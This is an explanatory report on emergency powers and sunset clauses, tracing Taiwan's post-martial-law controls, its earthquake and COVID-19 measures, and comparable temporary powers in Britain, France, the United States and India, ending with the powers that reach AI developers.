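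Censorship had also passed to a different authority. The magazine's staff collected eyewitness accounts of the raid in a memorial issue. Taipei's information bureau banned the issue because it "emphasizes separatist ideology" and suspended the magazine's licence for a year. The authorities issued about two dozen suspension orders against Freedom Era Weekly after martial law ended. That contradicts the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 1999* (2000), which said the publishing law had fallen into disuse since 1987. The law may have fallen into disuse later, and for most newspapers, but the authorities still used it against this magazine in the first two years.

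### The same charge under another law

There were other cases like Cheng's. In August 1987, six weeks after martial law ended, former political prisoners founded an association whose members included Tsai Yu-chuan and Hsu Tsao-teh. The authorities arrested both men that October for advocating independence. The High Court sentenced Hsu to ten years in prison for conspiring to seize state territory, according to the history in the Asia Pacific Forum's library. A military court had given Lei Chen the same term in 1960.

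Civilian courts sometimes protected defendants. In January 1988 the authorities arrested Chang Chi-lo, a visitor from Hong Kong, because a former girlfriend had reported him for joining a leftist magazine and a Communist organization at the age of 15. According to the Taipei Times, the magazine was not leftist. A court sentenced him to five years. The high court acquitted him more than once, but prosecutors kept reviving the case, and he could not go home until November 1990.

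In May 1991, days after the emergency ended, investigators arrested five people suspected of belonging to a banned independence group based in Tokyo. Students and professors protested in large numbers, and the deputy director of the Investigation Bureau resigned. On 17 May a court released four suspects on bail, and two hours later the Legislative Yuan abolished the Statute for Punishment of Rebellion, according to Amnesty International. Court officials said the four could still face charges under the Criminal Code.

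Article 100 of the Criminal Code punished anyone who committed an overt act intending to seize state territory or change the constitution illegally. The minimum sentence was seven years in prison, and ringleaders faced life. Amnesty International's *Amendment of Article 100 of the Criminal Code* (1992) reported that prosecutors charged the suspects under this article instead, and that three of them were sentenced to 18 months to two years that December. At least a dozen people faced Article 100 charges in 1991 for supporting independence. The repeal still helped them, because the old statute carried harsher penalties.

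The arrests led to a campaign against Article 100 itself. In September 1991 the scholar Li Chen-yuan and others launched the "100 Action Alliance". 蘇's *Lift the Yoke of Freedom of Expression* credits its protests with bringing about the article's amendment, which the Legislative Yuan passed on 15 May 1992. The amendment kept the crime but stopped the courts from punishing people who only spoke in favour of independence, according to a restricted report by the UK government. Three days later six independence activists and a member of the Chinese Communist Party left prison. One of them was Huang Hua, the former deputy editor of the Taiwan Political Review, who was serving a ten-year sentence. It was his fourth time in prison, according to the history in the Asia Pacific Forum's library.

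### What ended when

The Garrison Command lasted until 1992, five years after it lost its power over publications and civilian trials. The Publication Act lasted until 12 January 1999, as the Taipei Times noted.

| Control | Legal basis | Ended | Replacement law or successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trials of civilians | Martial Law Act | July 1987 | None; civilian courts took over |
| Ban on new parties | Martial law | July 1987, with limits | National Security Act, Article 2 |
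| Military censorship | Martial Law Act, Article 11 | July 1987 | None; the Publication Act already existed |
| Cap on newspapers | Ordinance of 1952 | January 1988 | None |
| The president's extra powers | Temporary Provisions | May 1991 | New articles of the constitution |
| Special sedition law | Statute for Punishment of Rebellion | May 1991 | None; Criminal Code, Article 100, already existed |
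| Prison for advocating independence | Criminal Code, Article 100 | May 1992 | Narrower version of Article 100 |
| Garrison Command | Military organization | 1992 | No replacement law |
| Civilian bans on publications | Publication Act | January 1999 | None |
| Bar on appeals against military convictions | National Security Act | Still in the 2022 text | Not applicable |

Ending a declaration does not end everything officials have been doing under it. The National Security Act was a replacement law in the strict sense, because the government wrote it to take over some of martial law's content. The Publication Act and Article 100 were older than martial law in Taiwan, and officials went back to them when they lost their stronger powers. Legislators had to deal with each separately, Article 100 in 1992 and the Publication Act in 1999.

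Writing the emergency into a law's title also did little to limit how long the law lasted. The National Security Act was supposed to apply "during" the period of mobilization. That period ended in 1991, but the Act is still in force, with those words removed from its title.

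## How does Taiwan limit emergency powers now?

Taiwan's president can still issue emergency decrees, but a decree lapses if the Legislative Yuan refuses to ratify it. This rule is in the Additional Articles, the constitutional amendments that replaced the Temporary Provisions in 1991. By 2020 a president had used the power only once, after an earthquake in 1999. In later crises the government relied on ordinary laws, some of them with end dates.

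### From a right to object to a duty to ratify

The Office of the President's *Constitution of the Republic of China (Taiwan) Additional Articles* allow emergency decrees on practically the same grounds as in 1948. The rules differ mostly in what happens after the president issues one.

| Step | Temporary Provisions (1948) | Additional Articles |
|---|---|---|
| When the power is available | Only during the period of mobilization | At any time |
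| Who decides | President, by cabinet resolution | President, by cabinet resolution |
| Submission to the Legislative Yuan | Not required | Within ten days |
| How legislators can stop a decree | By objecting, with a two-thirds vote if the cabinet sends the objection back | By refusing to ratify it |
| Required end date | None | None |

The president can now issue an emergency decree without keeping a wider state of emergency in force. The president cannot dissolve the Legislative Yuan while a decree or martial law is in effect. If the legislature has already been dissolved when the president issues a decree, it must reconvene within three days and vote on the decree within seven. If voters have already elected new members, those members vote on the decree after taking office.

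The Additional Articles kept the National Security Council, which the president had controlled under the Temporary Provisions, but require its organization to be set by law. Weakening any of these rules would be difficult because it would take a constitutional amendment. An amendment needs approval from three-quarters of the legislators present, with at least three-quarters of all legislators attending, and then from more than half of all eligible voters in a referendum.

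The ratification rule is not a sunset clause, though. It sets a deadline for sending a decree to the legislature but, except after a dissolution, no deadline for the vote. It also does not specify what happens if legislators never vote. Once they ratify a decree, they do not have to vote on it again. A decree with no end date could therefore last a long time, unless the courts objected.

### The earthquake decree of 1999

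The earthquake of 21 September 1999 killed more than 2,400 people. For several days the cabinet dismissed calls for an emergency decree as unnecessary, but it changed its mind, and President Lee Teng-hui issued one on 25 September. The Office of the President's *President Lee decrees emergency rule* (1999) lists the decree's 12 clauses. They allowed the government to borrow up to NT$80 billion outside the usual debt limits, take over private land, housing and vehicles, send in troops and evacuate residents by force. Anyone who hoarded goods or obstructed relief work faced one to seven years in prison or a fine. The last clause set the decree to expire on 24 March 2000.

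The Legislative Yuan ratified the emergency decree three days later by 201 votes to two, according to CBS News' *Taipei Gets Emergency Powers*. Chou Hsi-wei, a legislator from the ruling KMT, objected that it was really a long-term measure and would hinder democracy. The defence ministry felt it had to tell reporters that the decree was not martial law.

Some of Lee's opponents suspected that the KMT would use the earthquake to postpone the presidential election due in March 2000 if its candidate was doing badly. As a commentary in the Taipei Times (1999) noted, Lee did not clearly rule this out and said only that the constitution would decide everything. The suspicion was reasonable, since Chiang Ching-kuo had used the old emergency power to suspend an election in 1978. But the vote took place on 18 March, while the decree was still in force, and the KMT lost the presidency.

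The decree expired six days later. According to Hsieh Chih-cheng's *臺灣九二一災後生活重建機制的形成、演變與內容*, officials had been preparing for that date since November. Because the decree was going to end, the government drew up guidelines for the rest of the reconstruction and decided on a temporary law, inspired by the one Japan had passed after the 1995 Kobe earthquake. The legislature passed this law through the normal procedure, and it was in place by February 2000. It also had a fixed term, and lapsed on 4 February 2006 according to a legal opinion by the Taipei City Government (2006). The decree's end date seems to have helped by giving officials a reason to start preparing early.

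### How much a decree can leave to the cabinet

The end date did not limit what officials did during the six months, and several clauses were vague. One let the government "simplify relevant administrative procedures" despite seven named laws on planning, construction, land and the environment, but did not specify which procedures.

On 21 October the cabinet issued 14 points of rules to fill in the details. Premier Vincent Siew had said that the legislature did not need to approve them, and softened this position only after academics and opposition parties protested. Hsu Tzong-li, a legal scholar who later headed the Judicial Yuan, told the Taipei Times (1999) that if everybody agreed to forget about oversight the first time, perhaps nobody would insist on it later. The cabinet then sent the rules to the Legislative Yuan for information only. On 29 October legislators voted 110 to 79 to file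 them without a review.

The decree's reach was also growing. The Taipei Times reported that when another earthquake hit Chiayi on 22 October, officials said the existing decree could cover the relief work there. Critics alleged that the economics ministry would use the decree to push through a private power plant that local residents opposed. Officials denied this and, according to the Taipei Times, left the plant out of the rules. But the rules included a high-voltage transmission line, which opposition legislators said was unrelated to repairing earthquake damage.

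In December, 78 legislators asked the Grand Justices whether the cabinet's rules were constitutional. The answer, in the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation NO.543* (2002), set conditions for future decrees:

- A decree should be detailed enough for officials to carry out without further rules.
- If there is no time to settle technical details, the decree must state that rules will follow, and the cabinet can issue them only after the legislature has ratified the decree.
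- The Legislative Yuan must be able to review those rules, whatever the cabinet calls them.
- The rules expire with the decree.

The Chinese text of the ruling makes clear that only the supplementary rules, not the emergency decree itself, have to wait for ratification. If the decree had to wait too, the president could not act before the legislature did, which would defeat the decree's purpose. The official English translation can be read as requiring the decree to wait, and at least one legal scholar has described the ruling that way.

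The Grand Justices added that decrees are only for emergencies at a particular time or place. An open-ended decree would therefore probably be unconstitutional, although the Justices set no maximum length. They also held that legislators may ratify part of a decree but not rewrite it, and that any part of a decree lapses when a new law takes over its content. The second rule gives the legislature a way to end a decree it has already ratified.

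The ruling did not affect the 1999 decree. It came on 3 May 2002, more than two years after the decree had expired, and the Grand Justices excused the cabinet because the correct procedure had been unclear at the time.

One of them, Tung Hsiang-fei, dissented. He thought the president should have issued a second decree and submitted it for ratification, and pointed out that even Chiang Ching-kuo had supplemented his December 1978 decree with another in January 1979. This is a weak precedent, because Chiang's decrees did not need ratification, so he could easily issue a second one. But Tung's solution would have required legislators to vote on the details, which they had avoided in October 1999.

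### The COVID-19 special act

After 2002, presidents stopped using emergency decrees. In *Taiwan's Proactive Prevention of COVID-19 under Constitutionalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), Lee Chien-Liang attributes this partly to Interpretation 543, which made it harder to delegate power to officials through a decree than through a law. The government instead dealt with the SARS epidemic of 2003, a flood in 2009 and earthquakes in 2016 and 2018 by passing laws and issuing administrative orders.

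The SARS law expired on schedule at the end of 2004, but Taiwan moved its content into the permanent law on communicable diseases. In 2011, according to Verfassungsblog, the Grand Justices upheld the broad power in both laws to take "necessary measures", including short quarantines.

The Legislative Yuan passed a special act on COVID-19 on 25 February 2020. The act applied retroactively from 15 January and was due to end on 30 June 2021 unless the legislature extended it. Article 7 allowed the commander of the Central Epidemic Command Center, who was the health minister, to take "necessary response actions or measures" to control the disease. A separate clause set fines of up to NT$1 million, which was more than Taiwan's annual GDP per person.

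The minister used Article 7 to ban school pupils and teachers from travelling abroad, and to lift legal limits on the use of mobile phone data. Kuo (2020), in *A Liberal Darling or an Inadvertent Hand to Dictators?*, called Article 7 a blank cheque. The permanent disease law already had a catch-all clause, but it came at the end of a list of specific measures, which helped limit its meaning. Article 7 stood alone, so Kuo concluded that it must go further than that clause. Kuo accepted that the government had been open about its measures and had not used the pandemic to entrench itself, but objected that the wording would be dangerous under a worse government.

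Some politicians would have preferred an emergency decree. The Taipei Times reported that Jang Chyi-lu, a legislator from the small Taiwan People's Party, argued that restrictions under Article 7 might violate constitutional rights and that a decree would remove the doubt. An official defending the travel ban answered that the constitution allowed special laws in an emergency and that Article 7 was modelled on a similar power in Taiwan's disaster law, according to the same newspaper.

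Jang's proposal would probably have limited the government more than Article 7 did, though it sounds more drastic. After Interpretation 543, a decree would have had to describe the restrictions in some detail, and legislators would have voted on them within weeks. Under Article 7, legislators had approved the restrictions before anyone knew what they would be.

The Legislative Yuan extended the act twice, although Lee Chien-Liang had expected it to end on time, as the SARS law had. In May 2021 legislators added a year and doubled the budget to NT$840 billion. A year later they unanimously added another, to 30 June 2023, according to the European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan's *LY approves extension of Covid relief act*. The act then expired without being repealed, because under Taiwan's general law on legislation a law with a fixed term ends automatically when the term does. It had lasted almost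 three and a half years instead of the planned 17 months.

Legislators may have approved those extensions without thinking Article 7 was still needed, because the act also paid for economic relief and each extension renewed both the money and the emergency power. In August 2021 a policy foundation argued that the command centre's authority should be temporary. The Taipei Times reported that one of its members, the former legislator Arthur Chen, said the legislature had almost no control over the relief fund and that only one committee could oversee the centre. He also thought that once emergency measures had become routine, the government should give them a proper basis in law. Yet no legislator voted against the next extension. A separate, earlier expiry date for Article 7 would have allowed legislators to end it without cutting off relief payments.

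### Expiry dates with an elected parliament and a free press

The earthquake decree and the COVID-19 act both ended, a clear improvement on the Temporary Provisions. The legislators who voted on them also faced elections, and a crisis did not extend their terms. But expiry dates did not guarantee close scrutiny. In 1999 the legislature chose not to review the cabinet's rules, and in 2022 it renewed a very broad power with no votes against.

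Party politics probably explains some of this. The president's party controlled the legislature in 1999 and 2020, so the government could expect to win the votes. President Lai Ching-te, who took office in 2024, faces a legislature in which the KMT and the Taiwan People's Party can outvote his Democratic Progressive Party. Under the ratification rule, they could end any decree he issued, including a necessary one.

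Public criticism can also stop a proposed power from becoming law, so that it never needs an expiry date. In early 2023 the defence ministry proposed changes to Taiwan's law on defence mobilization, then withdrew them after critics objected to the controls they would have placed on the media and the internet. Under martial law, censors could have suppressed those objections.

The courts have been a less dependable check. In December 2024 the Legislative Yuan required at least ten justices to hear a constitutional case and at least nine to strike down a law. The Constitutional Court had too few justices in office to meet the new requirement. *Taiwan's constitutional court paralyzed by legislation it cannot review* (Hsu, 2025) reports that three of them insisted the court was bound by it. But on 19 December 2025 the court ruled the change unconstitutional, the Taipei Times reported. A government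 that lost a case over an emergency decree might use the justices' disagreement to question the judgment. Even a fully staffed court took more than two years to rule on the earthquake decree, which had been valid for only six months.

Taiwan has no separate emergency power for AI. The AI Basic Act, which the Legislative Yuan passed in December 2025, mainly sets out principles and assigns tasks to ministries. It does not authorize anyone to suspend a model in an emergency. If the government needed to suspend one and no other law allowed it, the president could issue an emergency decree, which the legislature would have to ratify.

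## Do expiry dates work elsewhere?

Expiry dates have ended or narrowed some emergency powers in other democracies, but governments have renewed many others for decades or made them permanent. An expiry date seems to work best when the people who vote on renewal are independent of the government and can accept the law that would apply if the power lapsed.

### What an expiry date is supposed to do

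Legislators used sunset clauses long before the term existed. Kouroutakis's *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* credits the term to Common Cause, an American group founded in 1970 to promote political accountability, and says it caught on after the Watergate scandal. People at the time hoped an expiry date would make governments and legislatures evaluate public agencies regularly and thoroughly.

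An expiry date changes the default, as Gersen argued, but it does not determine how legislators vote on renewal. Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, modelled that decision and concluded that renewal depends on the permanent law that would otherwise apply and whether certain key legislators find it acceptable, not on the temporary law itself. Suppose the police have a very broad temporary power to read messages, and would have no such power if it lapsed. Legislators who think the power much too broad may still renew it because they think having no such power would be worse.

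Kysar (2011) doubted that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Some critics of counter-terrorism laws go further and argue that expiry dates help entrench these laws, because a renewed law looks as if someone has examined it calmly, even if nobody has. In October 2016, the British home secretary's powers to restrict terrorism suspects were about to reach their five-year expiry date. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) reported that the House of Commons approved another term that month without debate.

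Expiry dates worked better in Australia. In 2003 its parliament let the security agency ASIO question and detain people who might know something about terrorism, even if they were not suspects. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that the next expiry date, and the expert review before it, would probably have no meaningful effect because politics would decide the matter. This was partly wrong, since parliament abolished the detention power in 2020, though ASIO had never used it. Parliament kept the questioning power and lowered its minimum age from 16 to 14.

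### Few statistics and many notorious cases

Little statistical work bears directly on expiry dates for emergency powers. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a 2025 study of American states by Jones and Quandt, which found that sunset laws worked best when lapse was a credible threat and renewal was an active choice. Without close review, the dates became symbolic. Those laws cover ordinary regulation, though, and legislators may be less willing to let emergency powers lapse than a licensing board, because they could be blamed for the next terrorist attack.

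About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared. In a 2022 study of natural disasters, they found that more people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. However, countries with strong executives may differ in other ways that affect disaster deaths. The study also mainly measured the size of the powers and how easily governments could invoke them, so it supports limits on emergency powers in general more than it supports expiry dates.

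Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases, and writers tend to choose notorious ones because nobody has much reason to write about a wartime regulation that lapsed on time. These cases help explain how expiry dates succeed or fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often each happens.

### Temporary powers that became permanent

Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act in April 1922, during serious violence over the partition of Ireland. The Act and its regulations let ministers intern people without trial and ban meetings and publications. It was supposed to last a year. Parliament renewed it annually until 1928, then extended it for five years. In 1933, long after the violence had subsided, parliament made the Act permanent, and it remained in force until 1973. Ministers used it mostly against the Catholic minority, who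 could never outvote the Ulster Unionists. Northern Ireland held elections, unlike Taiwan's national bodies, but the Unionists won a majority every time, so the same party always decided whether to renew the Act.

Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 became law eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings, which killed 21 people. It let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed it, passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and replaced it with the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. For more than a decade the Labour opposition voted against renewal, but the government had a majority and won every time. The renewals did produce one clear change in 1998, when a new Labour government let the exclusion power lapse while the rest of the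 Act continued.

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, while attackers were killing 130 people in and around Paris. Under a 1955 law, an emergency ends after 12 days unless parliament extends it. Parliament extended this one six times, until 1 November 2017. By then it had passed a replacement law that let officials search homes and confine suspects to a particular area without an emergency. The new law had better safeguards, since a judge had to authorize searches. Parliament set its most disputed parts to expire at the end of 2020, later postponed that date to July 2021, and then made those parts permanent.

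Legislators who renew an emergency power may be responding to a real danger, so a long series of renewals doesn't prove that an expiry date has failed. The Irish Republican Army was still bombing British cities in the 1990s. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that France's emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency within a week. Real danger is a weaker justification for the later move from a temporary law to a permanent one, because that move also removes the obligation to check whether the danger still exists.

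### One-year emergencies in the United States

A national emergency in the United States expires after a year unless the president renews it, and the president can do so alone. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, as Little recounts for History.com. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set the one-year limit for new ones. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that a declaration gives the president access to powers granted by many other laws, rather than by the Act itself.

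Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such resolutions unconstitutional. According to Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026), Congress now in effect needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency, because the president can veto the resolution. In 2019, for example, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

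The Act also requires both houses to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end. This is a review clause, because nothing happens if they don't meet. Congress ignored it for about four decades.

The Preamble put the number of current emergencies at 48. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Trump renewed it for the 47th time in November 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the renewal in two sentences, saying that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981. In September 2026 Trump also renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

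The full list gives a more balanced picture than the oldest cases. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 65 emergencies declared between November 1979 and May 2020. About 30 of them were still in force in June 2026. Presidents revoked most of the others, and a few, including the 2009 swine flu emergency, lapsed because nobody renewed them. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that President Biden signed.

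Some of these endings changed very little. In June 2012 President Obama declared a new emergency over Russian nuclear material. It protected the same property as an older emergency, which then expired in 2013. In 2018 an emergency over Iran dating from 1995 technically lapsed for two months because the previous renewal had come early, and the government then renewed it.

Expiry dates on ordinary laws can even lead to emergency declarations. The list includes six declarations, from 1983 to 2001, made to continue export controls. The controls rested on a statute with an expiry date, and each time Congress let it lapse, the president used emergency powers to keep the controls running. The sixth emergency was still in force in 2026, although Congress passed a new export control law in 2018.

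Most of the long-running emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments or groups, and Congress has often agreed with them. Their age is therefore weak evidence of abuse, but better evidence that a yearly deadline creates little scrutiny when the person who holds the power also renews it. In January 2026, according to Diamond, Trump extended an emergency over energy supply for a year without further explanation.

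### Section 215: records of almost every call

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, is a surveillance power that did expire. Before the Act, intelligence investigators could use a special court order to obtain records from four kinds of business, including vehicle rental firms. They needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended these orders to "any tangible thing", and investigators only had to state that they wanted it for an intelligence or terrorism investigation.

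Congress set an expiry date of 31 December 2005. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists six extensions between then and 2011, one for only five weeks and another inside a defence spending act. An early renewal did tighten the rules. Investigators had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation, and a senior FBI official had to approve requests for library records.

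Congress had renewed section 215 several times by 2013, although many of its members did not know about its most important use. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to collect records of almost every telephone call in the country, on the theory that all of them were relevant to terrorism investigations. A secret court had approved this, but the public did not find out until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized the programme. The government argued that Congress had approved it by renewing the law, but the court replied that Congress could not approve an interpretation that the public and many legislators had never heard of.

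The next expiry date fell on 1 June 2015, and Congress missed it by a day. On 2 June it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived section 215 but ended bulk collection. The Senate's leaders had wanted to renew the power unchanged and would probably have blocked a separate bill to narrow it. But because the power expired unless Congress renewed it, they could not preserve it by blocking reform. Earlier expiry dates had passed without any such reform, so the leak was also necessary.

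Section 215 expired again on 15 March 2020, along with two related powers. *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), by the law firm Wiley, called this surprising, since the government had for years described the powers as critical. Both houses had passed versions of a renewal bill but disagreed on the details. Trump, angry about the FBI's investigation of his 2016 campaign, then threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill. A year later, Congress had still not renewed any of the three powers.

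Oh's argument fits this outcome, because legislators could accept the consequences of the lapse. The older law on business records came back into force, investigators could still get subpoenas and warrants, and the NSA had already shut down its reduced phone-records programme in 2019. The lapse was also incomplete. Liu explains that the expired powers still applied to investigations begun, and offences committed, before the expiry date.

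### Section 702: a lapse that did not stop collection

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026, but agencies were still collecting messages under it that December. The section lets them require American communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, but not individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) puts the number of targets in 2025 at about 350,000. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search these without a warrant.

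Section 702 began as a response to an emergency. After September 2001 the Bush administration collected communications outside the existing law. When a court later required separate approval for each target, the administration complained of an "intelligence gap". Congress responded in August 2007 with a law that was to last 180 days, and passed section 702 in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal has set a new expiry date, and that Congress has generally changed the law through renewals.

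Some of those changes restricted the power and others expanded it. The April 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and increased training and oversight for FBI searches. But it also let agencies collect information on the international drug trade and widened the range of companies they could require to help. An expiry date gives supporters of a power a chance to expand it, as well as giving critics a chance to restrict it.

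FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law probably explains only part of the drop, since it codified approval procedures that the FBI had already adopted. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reported that supporters and critics could not agree on what the figures showed, even after 56 changes to the law.

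The 2024 renewal expired on 20 April 2026. Trump wanted to renew the law for 18 months without changes, but House Republicans concerned about privacy helped defeat both that and a five-year version. Congress then extended section 702 to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic of the law, did not block the extension. He said it "makes reform more likely and expiration makes reform less likely", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026). House Republicans had told him that the short extension would give them leverage in the negotiations.

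The House passed a second extension by 261 votes to 111, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) gave the new expiry date as 12 June. No deal followed, partly for a reason that had little to do with surveillance. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyalist, as acting head of the intelligence agencies, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal then collapsed. After another failed vote in the House, section 702 expired for the first time.

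Collection continued because a transition clause in the 2008 law keeps any order or directive already in force valid until its own expiry date. The court had reportedly approved a new one-year order in March 2026, about a month before the original deadline, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply and that the court can still hold them in contempt if they don't. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge the orders anyway. According to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), advocates on all sides thought such challenges would probably fail.

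If Congress has not acted by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. The president might also try to fill the gap with an executive order, without a vote in Congress. A week before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to identify what intelligence it would lose and, "if necessary", to draft an order authorizing surveillance to make up for it.

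Lauenroth argued in 2025 that the repeated renewals of section 702 show that expiry dates are valuable for debate. The events of 2026 partly support this. A president whose party controlled both houses could not get the renewal he wanted, and critics gained a real chance of winning a warrant requirement. But the debate had produced no reform by early December, and the lapse had not yet ended any surveillance because of the transition clause.

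### India's short internet shutdowns

India has some of the shortest expiry dates on any power over communication, and they have done little to prevent long shutdowns. Under rules from 2017, a national or state home secretary can suspend internet and phone services in a public emergency or for public safety. A committee of senior civil servants reviews each order, but neither parliament nor a court has to approve it.

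In August 2019 India's government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off phones and the internet there. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that an indefinite shutdown was unlawful, and required the authorities to publish their orders and review them regularly. Officials then issued one temporary order after another, each lasting a few weeks at most. They allowed slow mobile internet from January 2020, but did not fully restore high-speed service until February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

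In November 2020 India's national government limited each internet suspension order to 15 days, but did not limit how many orders an official could issue. When ethnic violence broke out in the state of Manipur in May 2023, the state suspended mobile internet and kept extending the ban, usually five days at a time. Apart from a few days in September, the ban lasted about seven months in much of the state.

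The violence in Manipur was serious and officials had reason to worry about online rumours and incitement, but reviewers had little evidence that cutting off the internet helped. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee found that neither the home ministry nor the telecommunications department kept central records of shutdowns. It recommended adding outsiders, such as retired judges, to the review committees. But new rules in 2024 left the reviews to civil servants and kept the 15-day limit.

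### Britain's Coronavirus Act

Most of the temporary powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired on time in March 2022. The government extended only a few minor ones and had given up some of the others early. The House of Commons had agreed to keep the powers at each of its first three six-monthly reviews, by 330 votes to 24, by 484 to 76, and then without a formal vote. The reviews had little visible effect, but the expiry date meant ministers would have had to ask for the powers again, at a time when they wanted to show that the pandemic was over.

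The Coronavirus Act is less of a success than it looks, because England's lockdowns did not depend on it. Ministers imposed them under a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date. They could bring regulations into force at once and ask Parliament to approve them within 28 days. Ministers could still order another lockdown after the Coronavirus Act's powers expired.

### Who renews, and what they can refuse

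| Power | Who renews it | Renewals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act 1922 | Parliament with a permanent one-party majority | Yearly to 1928, then for five years | Permanent in 1933 |
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 | Parliament | Regular votes and three new versions | Permanent replacement law in 2000 |
| France's state of emergency, 2015 | Parliament | Six | Ended in 2017, with a replacement law |
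| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | The president alone | 47 | Still in force |
| Section 215 | Congress | At least eight | Narrowed in 2015, expired in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Congress | Three long ones and several short ones | Expired in June 2026, but existing orders continue |
| India's internet shutdowns | Government officials | Every few days or weeks | Individual shutdowns end; the power is permanent |
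| Coronavirus Act 2020 | Parliament, on the government's proposal | Three reviews, and brief extensions of a few powers | Mostly expired in 2022 |

Who renews a power seems to matter most. The clearest comparison is between two kinds of power in the United States, because the country and often the politicians are the same. The president renews national emergencies alone, and one has been renewed 47 times. Congress has to renew surveillance laws, and it has refused twice since 2020. But surveillance also affects Americans more directly than most sanctions imposed under national emergencies, so the procedure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. And a parliamentary vote is a weak check if the government can always win it, as in Northern Ireland.

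Frequent renewal has not made up for a reviewer who isn't independent. India's officials had to renew some shutdowns every five days, far more often than Congress votes on section 702. Repeating a decision that often may make it a formality. The short extensions in 2026 did help critics, because the critics already had enough votes to block a long one. These cases don't point to an ideal interval between renewals.

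Information made a large difference to section 215. Congress kept renewing it while the phone-records programme was secret, then restricted it at the first expiry date after the leak. Secrecy is still a problem with section 702. On 30 April 2026, the day of the second extension, Wyden read into the record a letter from the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, who wanted the government to publish the March court order. The government had not published the order by late June.

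Legislators also need to be able to refuse one power without losing everything else in the bill. At the six-monthly reviews of the Coronavirus Act, British MPs could only keep or reject the temporary provisions together, whereas the exclusion power was treated separately in 1998, which allowed it to lapse. In November 2026 supporters of section 702 were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter opposing this from the organisation and 26 other groups. Congress had used the annual defence bill in December 2023 to extend section 702 for four months, so a member who wanted to reject the surveillance power would have had to vote against the defence bill as well.

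## Which existing emergency powers reach AI?

The two powers the US government used most forcefully on an AI developer in 2026 came from export-control law and procurement law. Neither power requires a declared emergency or sets an end date for the orders officials make under it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom also have wartime and other crisis powers that could reach AI companies, chips, data centres or networks. Most of these have a time limit, though the president largely decides when one of the American powers expires.

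### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that the president could direct industry during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the 1950 act's three remaining titles. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and require companies to accept them. Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to collect information from industry. The president can use Title I without declaring an emergency, and only has to deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

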